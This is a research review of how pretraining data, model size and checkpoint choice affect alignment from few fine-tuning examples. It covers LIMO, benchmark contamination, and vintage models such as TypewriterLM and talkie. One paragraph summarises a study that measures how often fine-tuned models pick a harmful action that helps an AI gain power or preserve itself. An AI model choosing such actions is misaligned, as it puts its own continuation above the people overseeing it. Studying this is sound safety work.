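Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, come closer to measuring how many examples a model needs, because they varied the amount of fine-tuning data as well as the pretraining mixture. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. For some models, 20% of the text was questions with reasoned answers, mostly about mathematics, code and science, while the baseline had none. They then fine-tuned each model on 4.8 million reasoning examples, and also fine-tuned a copy of the baseline on twice as many.

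| Reasoning data in pretraining | Fine-tuning data | Average score | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 29.9 | 30.6 |
| None | Double | 34.0 | 32.7 |
| Small, high-quality set | Standard | 37.3 | 34.1 |
| Large, diverse set | Standard | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Both sets | Standard | 51.0 | 49.8 |

The paper reports a baseline score of 26.6 in one place and 29.9 in another. The 26.6 appears to be an average over several fine-tuning sets, since the matching figure for the other models is such an average. The 29.9 comes from the same fine-tuning set as the last three rows, so it is the fairer baseline. If the doubled set was of the same kind, doubling raised the score by about 4 points rather than the 7 that the paper reports.

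Akter and colleagues showed that doubling the baseline's fine-tuning data was not enough to catch up with the other models, which is a narrower result than their conclusion that fine-tuning cannot compensate for a weak foundation. If every further doubling also added 4 points, the baseline would match the weakest of the other models with about 3.5 times the standard amount of fine-tuning data and the strongest with about 35 times. This extrapolation rests on only two measurements, and returns usually diminish, so the true multiples could be much higher or the gap could be permanent. The comparison is also uneven, because the other models had seen about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data before fine-tuning began, and doubling the baseline's examples probably brought it nowhere near that amount.

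Instruction-following scores depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. Models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 43.6 after fine-tuning on the small, high-quality set and 56.4 after fine-tuning on the large, mixed set, but the large set made them worse at mathematics. This 13-point difference in instruction following is nearly as large as the 16 points the baseline would have gained from diverse reasoning data in pretraining.

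Some benefits of pretraining data appear only after further training. Adding the high-quality set to the diverse one did not change the base model's average score (64.1 either way) but raised the score after fine-tuning by about 4 points. In *OctoThinker* (2025), a mid-training mixture with 1% instruction data gave better results than one without it, but only after 150 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning. A developer who compares base models before further training could easily miss such effects.

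### When it makes no difference where the data goes

An older result seems to suggest the opposite. The Chinese company DeepSeek added 5 million instruction items late in pretraining, and reported in its 2024 paper on DeepSeek LLM that the results were about the same as when it added those items during fine-tuning. On that evidence, a developer gains nothing by moving instruction data into pretraining.

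Both results can hold, because DeepSeek had far more instruction data. On Kotha and Liang's curve, a method that makes $D$ target tokens as useful as $kD$ lowers the loss by

$$\hat{L}_{\text{ref}}(D) - \hat{L}_{\text{ref}}(kD) = aD^{b}\,(1 - k^{b})$$

Since $b$ is negative, this gain shrinks as $D$ grows. With an invented exponent of $-0.3$, a schedule that lowered the loss by 0.1 when there were 1,000 examples would lower it by only about 0.008 when there were 5 million. A method can be several times as efficient and still make no visible difference to the final model if the data is plentiful. For few-example alignment, the experiment with scarce data is the more relevant one, even though its models were tiny. (The gain may also be small at the very lowest amounts, because Lin and colleagues found that a pretrained model's curve is shallow there as well.)

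The experiments also differed in what they changed. DeepSeek moved a fixed set of items from one stage to a nearby one. Akter and colleagues gave some models a large amount of extra reasoning data and never gave the baseline an equal amount, so their gap reflects more data as well as earlier data. Kotha and Liang held the total fixed but could place some of it from the start of training, and on Flan this early placement produced more than half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If instructions help mainly when a model sees them alongside general text over a long period, moving them from fine-tuning into the last part of pretraining should not help much.

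### What survives later fine-tuning

Pretraining data can also affect how an assistant behaves after extensive fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. One model was also trained on about 1% extra data, made up of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. All the models then received the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The test described a scenario and offered two actions, one of which was harmful but would help an AI gain power or preserve itself. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the extra documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the control.

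A large effect remained even after fine-tuning on about 2,000 times as many conversations as LIMA has examples. But the fine-tuning data contained little to overwrite it, since most of the safety examples concerned misuse and toxic content, not an AI's own ambitions. The team had also written the synthetic documents around the same scenarios as these test questions, and they trained only one model for each condition.

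Documents about badly behaved AIs in the pretraining corpus raised the base model's rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51%, but after fine-tuning that model did better than the control. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear idea of it.

Timing mattered little for the good documents. When the team added them only in a final 1 billion tokens of training, the fine-tuned model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time. When the documents appeared throughout training, the rate was 13.2%, though the model also saw about eleven times as much of this text. Minder and colleagues found a much larger advantage for early exposure in their 3B model, so the best time to add such text remains unclear. For code, Liu and colleagues found that starting late was a disadvantage that a higher proportion of code could not make up for.

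*Safety Pretraining* (2025) tested whether safe behaviour lasts through fine-tuning unrelated to safety. After instruction tuning for safety, all the models resisted most harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics problems, the models that had learned safety only from instruction tuning became much easier to misuse, while those with safety data in pretraining became only slightly easier to misuse. Like Tice and colleagues' experiment, this one measured behaviour after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. Neither study tested whether the better-prepared models would have needed fewer safety examples to learn safe behaviour.

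## Released models of equal size with different pretraining

Training a large model twice to test one pretraining ingredient is expensive, so most teams that run such tests use small models. A cheaper test is to take two released models with the same number of parameters but different pretraining and tune both on the same small dataset. However, developers change many things between releases, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one ingredient. The comparisons so far suggest that models of equal size can perform very differently after tuning on several hundred examples, while older and newer models perform almost equally well after a hundred thousand or more.

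### Two generations of Qwen

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied LIMA's idea to difficult mathematics in *LIMO*. They hypothesize that a model with the right knowledge from pretraining needs only a few demonstrations of how to reason at length. They point out that pretraining now supplies much more of that knowledge. By their figures, Llama 3's mathematical reasoning data alone had about twice as many tokens as all of Llama 2's training data.

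The first version of their dataset, from February 2025, had 817 worked problems, and a revision in July had 800. For the revision, the team started with tens of millions of problems and discarded any that a small mathematics model could solve within four attempts. They then kept the 2,125 that a stronger model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. Three reasoning models wrote solutions, and a scoring rule favoured long solutions with many words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore".

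Ye and colleagues tuned two 32-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on these examples. AIME is an American competition for strong school students, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 easier competition problems.

| Tuning data | Test | Qwen1.5 32B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 817 examples | AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 57.1% |
| 817 examples | MATH-500 | 60.4% | 94.8% |
| 800 examples | AIME 2024 | 9.2% | 63.3% |
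| 800 examples | MATH-500 | 65.2% | 95.6% |

The team also tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on the 800 examples. AIME scores rose from 2.5% at 3B to 63.3% at 32B and 68.3% at 72B. The older 32B model scored much closer to the Qwen2.5 3B model than to the Qwen2.5 32B model. Parameter count clearly mattered within the Qwen2.5 generation, but 32 billion parameters did not guarantee that 800 examples would be enough.

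The gain from 32B to 72B is less certain. The test has 30 problems with four attempts at each, so five percentage points is six attempts out of 120. On MATH-500, the 72B model did slightly worse than the 32B one (94.8% against 95.6%). The team also used the same training recipe for all five sizes, which may have suited some better than others.

For the 32B model alone, the team varied the number of examples:

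| Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| 400 | 57.5% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% |
| 2,000 | 69.6% | 95.8% |

With 2,000 examples, the 32B model did about as well on AIME as the 72B model did with 800. Two and a half times the data made up for a model less than half the size, whereas GPT-2 and early work on Python showed that it took about a hundred times the data to make up for a smaller model. The AIME scores are too noisy for the ratio to be precise. Ye and colleagues did not run the same series on Qwen1.5, so it is unclear whether any number of examples would have raised its score from 9.2% to 63%.

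It is also hard to attribute the whole difference to pretraining, as the team does, because Alibaba had already instruction-tuned both starting models, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and had changed its instruction tuning between generations. The experiment therefore tests how a finished assistant learns long reasoning, and provides little evidence about turning a base model into an assistant. The examples may also have favoured the newer model. Two of the three models that wrote the solutions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, are descendants of Qwen2.5 32B, so their way of reasoning was probably easier for it to learn.

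### Test questions in the pretraining data

Another possibility is that Qwen2.5 had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
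| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, before the two tests in the last columns existed. Its ability to finish older questions is hard to explain unless they were in its training data. The math version also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar check on Qwen2.5 32B, the size that LIMO used. Given 80% of each question, the model answered 60.0% of MATH-500 correctly and 3.3% of AIME 2025. Some of that gap must come from difficulty, since AIME problems are much harder and 80% of an easy question is sometimes enough to answer it. Exact completion is better evidence of memorisation, and the cleanest comparison is between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 because they are the same kind of exam.

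LIMO's MATH-500 scores are therefore a doubtful measure of reasoning. Ye and colleagues removed overlaps between their own examples and the tests, but they could not remove any test problems from Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Memorisation is still unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The project page for GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025) reports that the 817-example model scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, shortly after the exam. Ye and colleagues also collected problems from a 2024 Chinese school competition to reduce the risk of leaked questions, and tuning on the 800 examples raised Qwen2.5's score on them from 27.3% to 84.2%. They tested Qwen1.5 only on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, so the gap between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 on fresh questions is unknown.

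Wu, Zhang and colleagues also show how leaked questions can make almost any brief training look effective. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with rewards assigned at random. Its MATH-500 score rose noticeably, whereas Llama's hardly changed or fell. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards gave Qwen no reliable improvement. Part of the MATH-500 gain came from format, because the chat template had lowered the model's starting score and training largely restored what it could already do without the template. When a surprisingly small tuning set works on one model family, leaked questions and recovery from a poorly suited template might also be the reason.

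### Giving every model the same preparation

Pretraining can prepare a model for a test even if the training data contains none of the test's questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. Their examples include adding instruction data to pretraining, rewriting web text as questions and answers, and choosing a pretraining mixture by how well trial models do on benchmarks. They consider the practice legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between base models misleading.

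"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" corrects for differences in pretraining by tuning every model on the same large set of task examples before comparing scores. Models that had already seen many similar examples in pretraining gain little from this tuning, while those that had seen none catch up. The paper tests the method on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The shared tuning set for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. For GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, it was about 600,000 worked problems.

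To measure the gap between generations, the team fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $C$ is pretraining compute, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and $c_e$ is the point on the $\log C$ scale where a model starts to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is then the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

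| Test | Newer models' advantage before shared tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |

About 93% of the gap between older and newer models on MMLU and 97% of the gap on GSM8K disappeared, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Older models often rose from chance level to a respectable score, while newer ones gained less. Searching for better learning rates for the newer models did not change the MMLU result, so a poor choice of learning rate does not seem to explain their smaller gains.

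Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could not inspect most of the newer models' pretraining data, so they tested their explanation indirectly on older models. When they tuned one of the two groups they compared on the task data, it gained an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the real gaps between older and newer models. Tuning both groups on the task data then removed the advantage.

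A second test changed only the format of the questions. On ARC, a school science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the usual method scores a model by which answer text it rates most probable. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When the team listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, their advantage almost vanished when the team scored answer text instead. The newer models apparently knew little more than the older ones for the same compute, but they were better at answering in the required form. Under LIMA's hypothesis, models learn this during alignment, but here they seem to have learned it in pretraining.

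The same correction removed the apparent advantage of some model families over others. Before tuning, Qwen 1.5, which had instruction data in its pretraining, scored far above Llama 2 and Pythia, and every Pythia model scored no better than guessing. After the same tuning, all three families followed much the same curve of accuracy against compute. Llama 3 8B also nearly matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times the parameters but used similar total compute because it trained on far fewer tokens. On these tests, longer pretraining seems to have been a good substitute for size, and a better one than the translation and summarisation experiments of Zhang, Liu and colleagues would suggest.

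Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) report evidence for the same conclusion in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA at 3B, 7B and 13B and found that models with equal pretraining loss performed alike after tuning, regardless of size. A larger model reaches a low loss sooner, but this evidence suggests it has no further advantage over a smaller model that reaches the same loss.

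### Few examples and many

The amount of tuning data probably explains much of the difference between LIMO's 54-point gap and the gaps that shrink to half a point. A head start from pretraining should matter most when examples are few, as it does in the formula for pre-learned data size, and tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems can make up for most of what a model missed. The gaps are also not directly comparable, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models with equal compute on fairly easy mathematics, while Ye and colleagues compared models with equal parameter counts on a very hard exam.

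Intermediate results from the MMLU tuning runs show how data and compute trade off. Using only the older models, the team estimated how much pretraining compute a model needed before it could beat guessing:

| Task examples seen in tuning | Compute needed to beat guessing |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations |
| 6,400 | $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 16,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 64,000 | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ |

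The first figure is roughly the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B, and the last is roughly the compute used to train Pythia 410M. A weaker base model therefore needed tens of thousands of examples to do what a stronger one could do with none. Snell and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a test of grammatical judgement, where smaller tuning sets lifted only the stronger checkpoints above guessing. These results support the popular rule about small models for one kind of skill, if "small" refers to pretraining compute rather than parameter count. The MMLU thresholds come from one curve fitted across several model families, so they would not predict any single model well.

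The correction cannot be applied to few-example alignment unchanged, because 100,000 shared examples would erase the very difference in question. It could still supply the ceiling against which to judge small datasets. A team could tune each base model $M$ on a large shared instruction set of $D_{\max}$ examples and record its score, then tune fresh copies on 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples. With $P(M, D)$ as the score after $D$ examples, the data requirement would be

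$$n_M = \min\{D : P(M, D) \ge 0.9\,P(M, D_{\max})\}$$

The 90% threshold is arbitrary, but it is relative to each model's own best level. The next step is to relate $\log n_M$ to parameter count, number of pretraining tokens and whether the developer disclosed instruction data. If models with instruction data needed fewer examples but their best level was no higher at equal compute, the saving would come from having already seen instruction data in pretraining. If, among models without such data, the larger ones needed fewer examples, the saving would come from size.

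Alignment is harder to score than MMLU answers. A large shared set of examples written in one assistant's style would favour any base model pretrained on that assistant's output, and a judge that scores that style higher would add to the bias. Checkable instructions would reduce the problem but would cover only a narrow part of an assistant's work.

### Counting bits instead of examples

The number of examples is also an imprecise measure of alignment data, because a long wikiHow article in LIMA and a one-word answer in FLAN each count as one. Even when two examples are equally long, a model can learn less from one of them if it could already predict that one almost perfectly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid this problem by using task complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that brings a model to a target score.

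To store training examples in as few bits as possible, Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the model's own predictions. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store an example $x$ in about

$$-\sum_t \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

bits. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token it considers nearly certain costs almost nothing. The program unpacks the examples, trains the model on them and then answers the test questions. Its code adds only about 3,000 bits, because the team does not count standard software libraries.

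The team also tried prompts, some in the style of URIAL, and small sets of extra weights, and kept the best score at each program length. Prompts scored best at the shortest lengths, training on a subset of examples at intermediate lengths, and stored weights at the longest. The team could not have plotted all three methods on one curve by number of examples.

For a sense of scale, LIMA's 750,000 tokens would take about 1.9 million bits at an assumed 2.5 bits per token. Here are the best scores on GSM8K for models taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining:

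| Model | Best score | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 58.4% | $5 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.6% | $5 \times 10^{6}$ |
| Olmo 3 32B | about 78% | about $1.2 \times 10^{6}$ |

The comparison between the two Olmo models comes closest to isolating the effect of size. The 32B model needed about a quarter as many bits to get near its best score as the 7B model needed to get near its own. The difference is far larger when both models have the same target score. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 characters of plain text, took the 32B model to 72.2%, which the 7B model did not reach with a program of any length.

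Olmo 3 7B reached its best score on IFEval, 68.5%, with a program of about $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits (3 megabytes), roughly 13 times the estimate for LIMA's whole dataset. The three models needed programs of similar length on this test of checkable instructions. LIMA's examples might still be enough to make Olmo 3 7B an assistant, because IFEval tests exact compliance with rules such as avoiding commas, and a pleasant, helpful answer can break them.

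Bits also have a drawback when the models differ in size. A larger model usually predicts text better, so the same 1,000 examples compress to fewer bits. Its task complexity could therefore be lower even if both models needed the same examples. A modest difference, such as the factor of four on GSM8K, could partly reflect better compression, and reporting both units would show how much.

### Where the base model begins

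The choice of checkpoint can matter more than the choice between 7 and 32 billion parameters. After Olmo 3 7B had gone through its developer's full post-training, lengthening the program beyond about $10^4$ bits hardly changed its score on IFEval or GSM8K. Before post-training, the model needed a program 2,500 times longer than that to reach its best IFEval score, and one 500 times longer to reach its best GSM8K score.

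Vergara-Browne and colleagues caution that the post-training of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain the drop. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. The drop is therefore weak evidence that post-training makes a model easier to adapt to anything new. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that earlier training on a task can replace nearly all of the information a developer would otherwise have to supply.

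Mid-training falls between the two checkpoints. The study used Olmo 3 models from before that stage, so they had not trained on the 1.45 million assistant documents that their developer added during it. Those documents cannot explain why the 7B and 32B models needed programs of similar length on IFEval. Earlier assistant-like text might explain it, since the filter for Olmo 3's web pages was trained partly on chatbot conversations.

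Most people who tune "the Olmo 3 base model" start from the version released after mid-training. Its task complexity on IFEval is probably between $10^4$ and $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits, a range wide enough to hide almost any effect of size. Two teams could tune models with the same name and parameter count on the same data and disagree about how many examples are enough because one of them started from the earlier checkpoint.

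Comparing every model at the end of its first stage does not fully solve the problem, because developers divide pretraining differently. Olmo 3 7B had 5.93 trillion tokens in its first stage and 150 billion in the later ones, so only about 2% of its pretraining was still to come. SmolLM3 had 8 trillion tokens in its first stage and 3.2 trillion afterward, so more than a quarter was still to come, and its learning rate had not yet begun to fall. SmolLM3, the 3B model in the comparison, was therefore much further from finished than the other two models, as well as smaller.

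## Models trained only on text older than chatbots

Nearly all the base models compared so far were trained on web text, which has included advice forums for decades and chatbot output since late 2022. Vintage models, trained only on text from before a historical cutoff date, come closest to being free of chat data. The best-documented one, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text up to 1913, did about as well after tuning on 1,030 examples as after tuning on 287,860, though neither version is a strong assistant. Nobody seems to have published the cleaner experiment of tuning a vintage model and a matching web-trained model on the same few examples.

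Using older web-trained models is a less drastic way to avoid chatbot text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" base model because newer base models may have learned from other models' output. LLaMA and Pythia were also trained only on text collected before ChatGPT's release, and they refuse some harmful requests before any tuning. But LLaMA's training data still included billions of tokens from Stack Exchange. Vintage models go further by also leaving out web forums and how-to sites.

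### TypewriterLM and its thousand examples

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its training corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. The team trained the model on about 140 billion tokens by going through this corpus about 2.6 times. LLaMA 7B is almost the same size but was trained on seven times as many tokens.

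A model trained only on text older than chatbots can still learn what an answer looks like, because old text contains people answering questions. TypewriterLM's corpus, for example, includes 39 million tokens of trial proceedings from London's Old Bailey and 193 million tokens of parliamentary debates. Its books may also include catechisms and advice manuals.

Ordinary instruction data would have taught TypewriterLM modern words and ideas along with the assistant's format. To prevent this, the team built the responses from passages in historical documents and restricted their vocabulary. If $V(p)$ is the set of words in a source passage $p$, and $A$ is a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", a response $y$ is acceptable only if

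$$\mathrm{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A$$

Any number in the response must also appear in the passage. A program checked every response and discarded those that broke the rule, allowing for some changes of word form and for scanning errors such as two words run together.

This rule controls which words a response contains, but not how those words are arranged or which responses enter the dataset. For History-LIMA, the resulting set of 1,000 examples, a modern language model ranked the candidates by quality and by whether they made sense on their own. Claude Opus then wrote an instruction to fit each chosen response, and people checked the instructions for modern knowledge. The ranking may well have favoured passages that already read like an assistant's answers.

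As in LIMA, the team added 30 dialogues. Half came from catechisms and literary exchanges, including some by Lucian and Dickens. The other half came from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the original speeches as the assistant's replies.

To build the larger dataset, History-SelfInstruct, the team trained TypewriterLM's base model on the 1,000 examples to write a question for a given answer. The model then wrote questions for a large collection of responses that met the vocabulary rule. The team kept the 287,860 pairs in which a language model judged that the question and answer fitted together.

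The team tuned a separate copy of the base model on each dataset, using LoRA. They also trained the model's token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) and its output layer so it could learn the chat template's markers, which do not occur in text from 1913. The first copy trained for fifteen passes over 1,030 examples in batches of 16, or about 970 updates. The second trained for one pass over the larger dataset in batches of 64, or about 4,500 updates. The second copy had 280 times as many examples in its dataset but received fewer than five times as many updates.

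### How the two versions compare

Luo and colleagues compared the two versions with GPT-1900 rather than with each other. GPT-1900 is a vintage model with 3.29 billion parameters, which its developer tuned on answers from modern language models. The comparisons used 388 AlpacaEval prompts that a model without modern knowledge could plausibly answer, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

They also asked each version about historical events. The strict score required the right year and correct information beyond what the question contained, while the relaxed score required only some correct extra information. Finally, they measured how well the models predicted descriptions of events, in bits per byte:

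$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\ln p(\text{text})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

A lower value means better prediction. The results for events refer to those from before the 1913 cutoff.

| Measure | Base model | 1,030 examples | 287,860 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-1900 | not reported | 43.4% | 45.1% |
| Events recalled, strict | not reported | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Events recalled, relaxed | not reported | 22.6% | 25.4% |
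| Bits per byte | 1.235 | 1.958 | 1.227 |

The win rates differ by the equivalent of about seven prompts out of 388, too few to show that either version is better. The strict recall scores differ by about six events out of 563. Hundreds of thousands of extra pairs brought little measurable benefit. This is evidence against the idea that a base model without chat data needs an enormous tuning set to reach its own best level.

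This is weaker evidence than the numbers of examples suggest. The model that wrote the questions for the larger set had learned from the smaller one, so the extra pairs may have added little variety, much like the extra Stack Exchange examples in LIMA's 7B test. The team did not test smaller sets or report the untuned model's win rate, so it is unclear how much the 1,030 examples improved the model, or whether 100 would have done as well.

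GPT-1900 beat both versions despite having less than half as many parameters. It is not necessarily the better assistant, because GPT-4o mini's judgments may be biased toward the modern style that GPT-1900 learned in tuning. Luo and colleagues also report that TypewriterLM is competitive with other vintage models on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, but that is a low standard because GPT-1900 satisfied only 19.3% of individual instructions under strict scoring.

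The printed answers suggest that the version tuned on 1,030 examples learned the form of a reply better than it learned to give a correct one. Asked for the meaning of "train", it replied like an old dictionary, with "a body of cars, either passenger or freight, drawn by a locomotive". It defined a wheel as a disk turned by a locomotive, which is a poor definition but clearly an attempt to answer the question.

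Luo and colleagues kept the small set small partly to preserve the model's historical language, but the version tuned on it became much worse at predicting historical descriptions, while the version tuned on the larger set stayed close to the base model. This is probably because the small set was repeated 15 times during tuning. LIMA's predictions also got worse during tuning while its answers improved, so worse predictions may not matter much for chat. Still, fewer passes or a lower learning rate might have produced a better assistant from the same examples.

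### talkie and its web-trained twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger vintage model with a much better comparison model. The base model, talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team also trained a twin with the same architecture and compute. According to its download page, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin was trained on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, which probably includes some chatbot text.

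The twins have the same parameter count and pretraining length but were trained on different corpora. The web twin did better on standard tests on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers. These results are for the base models, and Levine and colleagues report no equivalent comparison after tuning.

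The talkie model was tuned in three stages. The first stage fine-tuned the base model on instruction-response pairs extracted from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the model's answers to synthetic prompts, and the model was trained to favour the better ones. During this stage, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The third stage fine-tuned the model on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

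The starting rating of 2.0 is the closest available measure of what the old manuals achieved alone, and it is poor. But Levine and colleagues do not give the number of pairs, so this may not have been few-example alignment, and they do not report a rating for the web twin after the same tuning. The low rating could reflect the lack of chat data in pretraining, the weakness of the base model, or the examples themselves, since recipes and dictionary entries are poor practice for summarising a document or continuing a conversation.

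The improvement to 3.4 came from a modern judge, so it is weak evidence of what old text can teach. Training with such a judge exposes the finished assistant to chatbot influence, even though the base model may be nearly free of it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier 7B version came out of it speaking in "listicles", web articles written as lists.

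*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, finds that after this extra training, talkie struggled even with questions that ask a model to fill in a missing passage. Yet it beat GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical context. Its pretraining gave it useful material for writing such passages, but its tuning did not reliably teach it to handle the fill-in format.

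### The same examples for both twins

Two experiments come close to the missing comparison, though both concern programming. In one, Levine and colleagues put a few Python functions in the prompt and asked pairs of vintage and web-trained models to write new ones. The models in each pair had the same architecture, and training compute varied across pairs. The researchers counted a problem as solved if a model got it right at least once in 100 attempts.

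The vintage models did far worse, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to functions in the prompt. In the best of these, the prompt contained a function that encoded text by shifting each letter forward, and talkie wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A few examples let it copy and adapt a pattern but didn't make up for the absence of computer code in its training data.

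The other experiment used many more examples. *talkie-1930-coder*, by the developer ricdomolm, describes fine-tuning talkie and its web twin on the same 100,000 records of software agents working on programming tasks. The tuned models then tried to fix real bugs in 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software engineering. The vintage model solved 4.48%, averaged over five runs, and the web twin solved 5.75%, averaged over three. The difference is about six tasks, and the margins of error overlap.

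The contrast fits the earlier finding that older and newer models become much more alike after tuning on a large shared dataset. But it does not prove that the extra examples closed the gap, because the two programming tests are very different and both tuned models scored close to zero on the harder one. After a few examples, the gap would probably be smaller for chat than for Python, since the old corpus is full of letters, advice and explanations but contains no programs.

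### Weak models, old language and leaked text

Scanned books contain many transcription errors, so a model learns less per token from them than from clean text. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions was only about 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The web twin therefore probably learned more from its 260 billion tokens than talkie did from the same number, even apart from the difference in content.

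Modern tests can also make vintage models look weaker than they are. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to separate ability from familiarity with modern English. They selected questions about fairly timeless activities and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the prose of around 1800. These are the percentages that each base model answered correctly:

| Base model | Parameters | Original test | Rewritten questions |
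|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 50.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 68.4 | 53.8 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24B | 35.9 | 39.0 |
| talkie-1930 | 13B | 49.8 | 52.2 |

TypewriterLM's gap behind GPT-2 XL shrank from 15 points to 2, and talkie nearly matched Qwen3-4B. An unfamiliar style therefore explains much of the vintage models' disadvantage on this test. But TypewriterLM still did no better than GPT-2 XL, which has about a fifth as many parameters. If TypewriterLM is a poor assistant after 1,000 examples, general weakness is at least as plausible an explanation as the lack of chat data.

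Leakage of text from after the cutoff is a smaller problem here than for historians. Talkie has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year of Czechoslovakia's founding, and Luo and colleagues identified a likely source, a periodical that began in 1882 but continued after the cutoff. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a similar mistake with a congressional journal that began in 1789.

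Tests of a finished model can miss text from after its cutoff date. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with an intended cutoff of 1840. Liu searched its corpus for signs of later text that the original filters had not covered, and found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. None of the tests on the model had revealed this.

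Misdated text matters for few-example alignment only if it contains chatbot text, and a journal from 1964 does not. Modern models that write prompts, choose examples or judge answers are a much more likely source of chatbot habits. History-LIMA limits the influence of modern models better than talkie's tuning does, but does not remove it.

### What a thousand examples could show

If a 7B vintage model became a good assistant after tuning on 1,000 examples with little modern influence, that would show that few-example alignment at that size doesn't require chatbot transcripts or web forums in pretraining. Such text might still reduce the number of examples needed, since a web-trained model of the same size might need only 50. Finding out whether a smaller vintage model needs more examples would require a separate test.

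A failure would be harder to interpret. The pretraining data might lack suitable text or contain too many transcription errors, or the model might have had too little pretraining. Tuning another copy on a much larger and more varied set would help separate these causes from a lack of tuning examples. If that copy succeeded, the first had too few examples, but if both reached the same low level, the base model would probably be the limit. TypewriterLM's results look more like a base model limit, though its two tuning sets are similar enough to leave some doubt.

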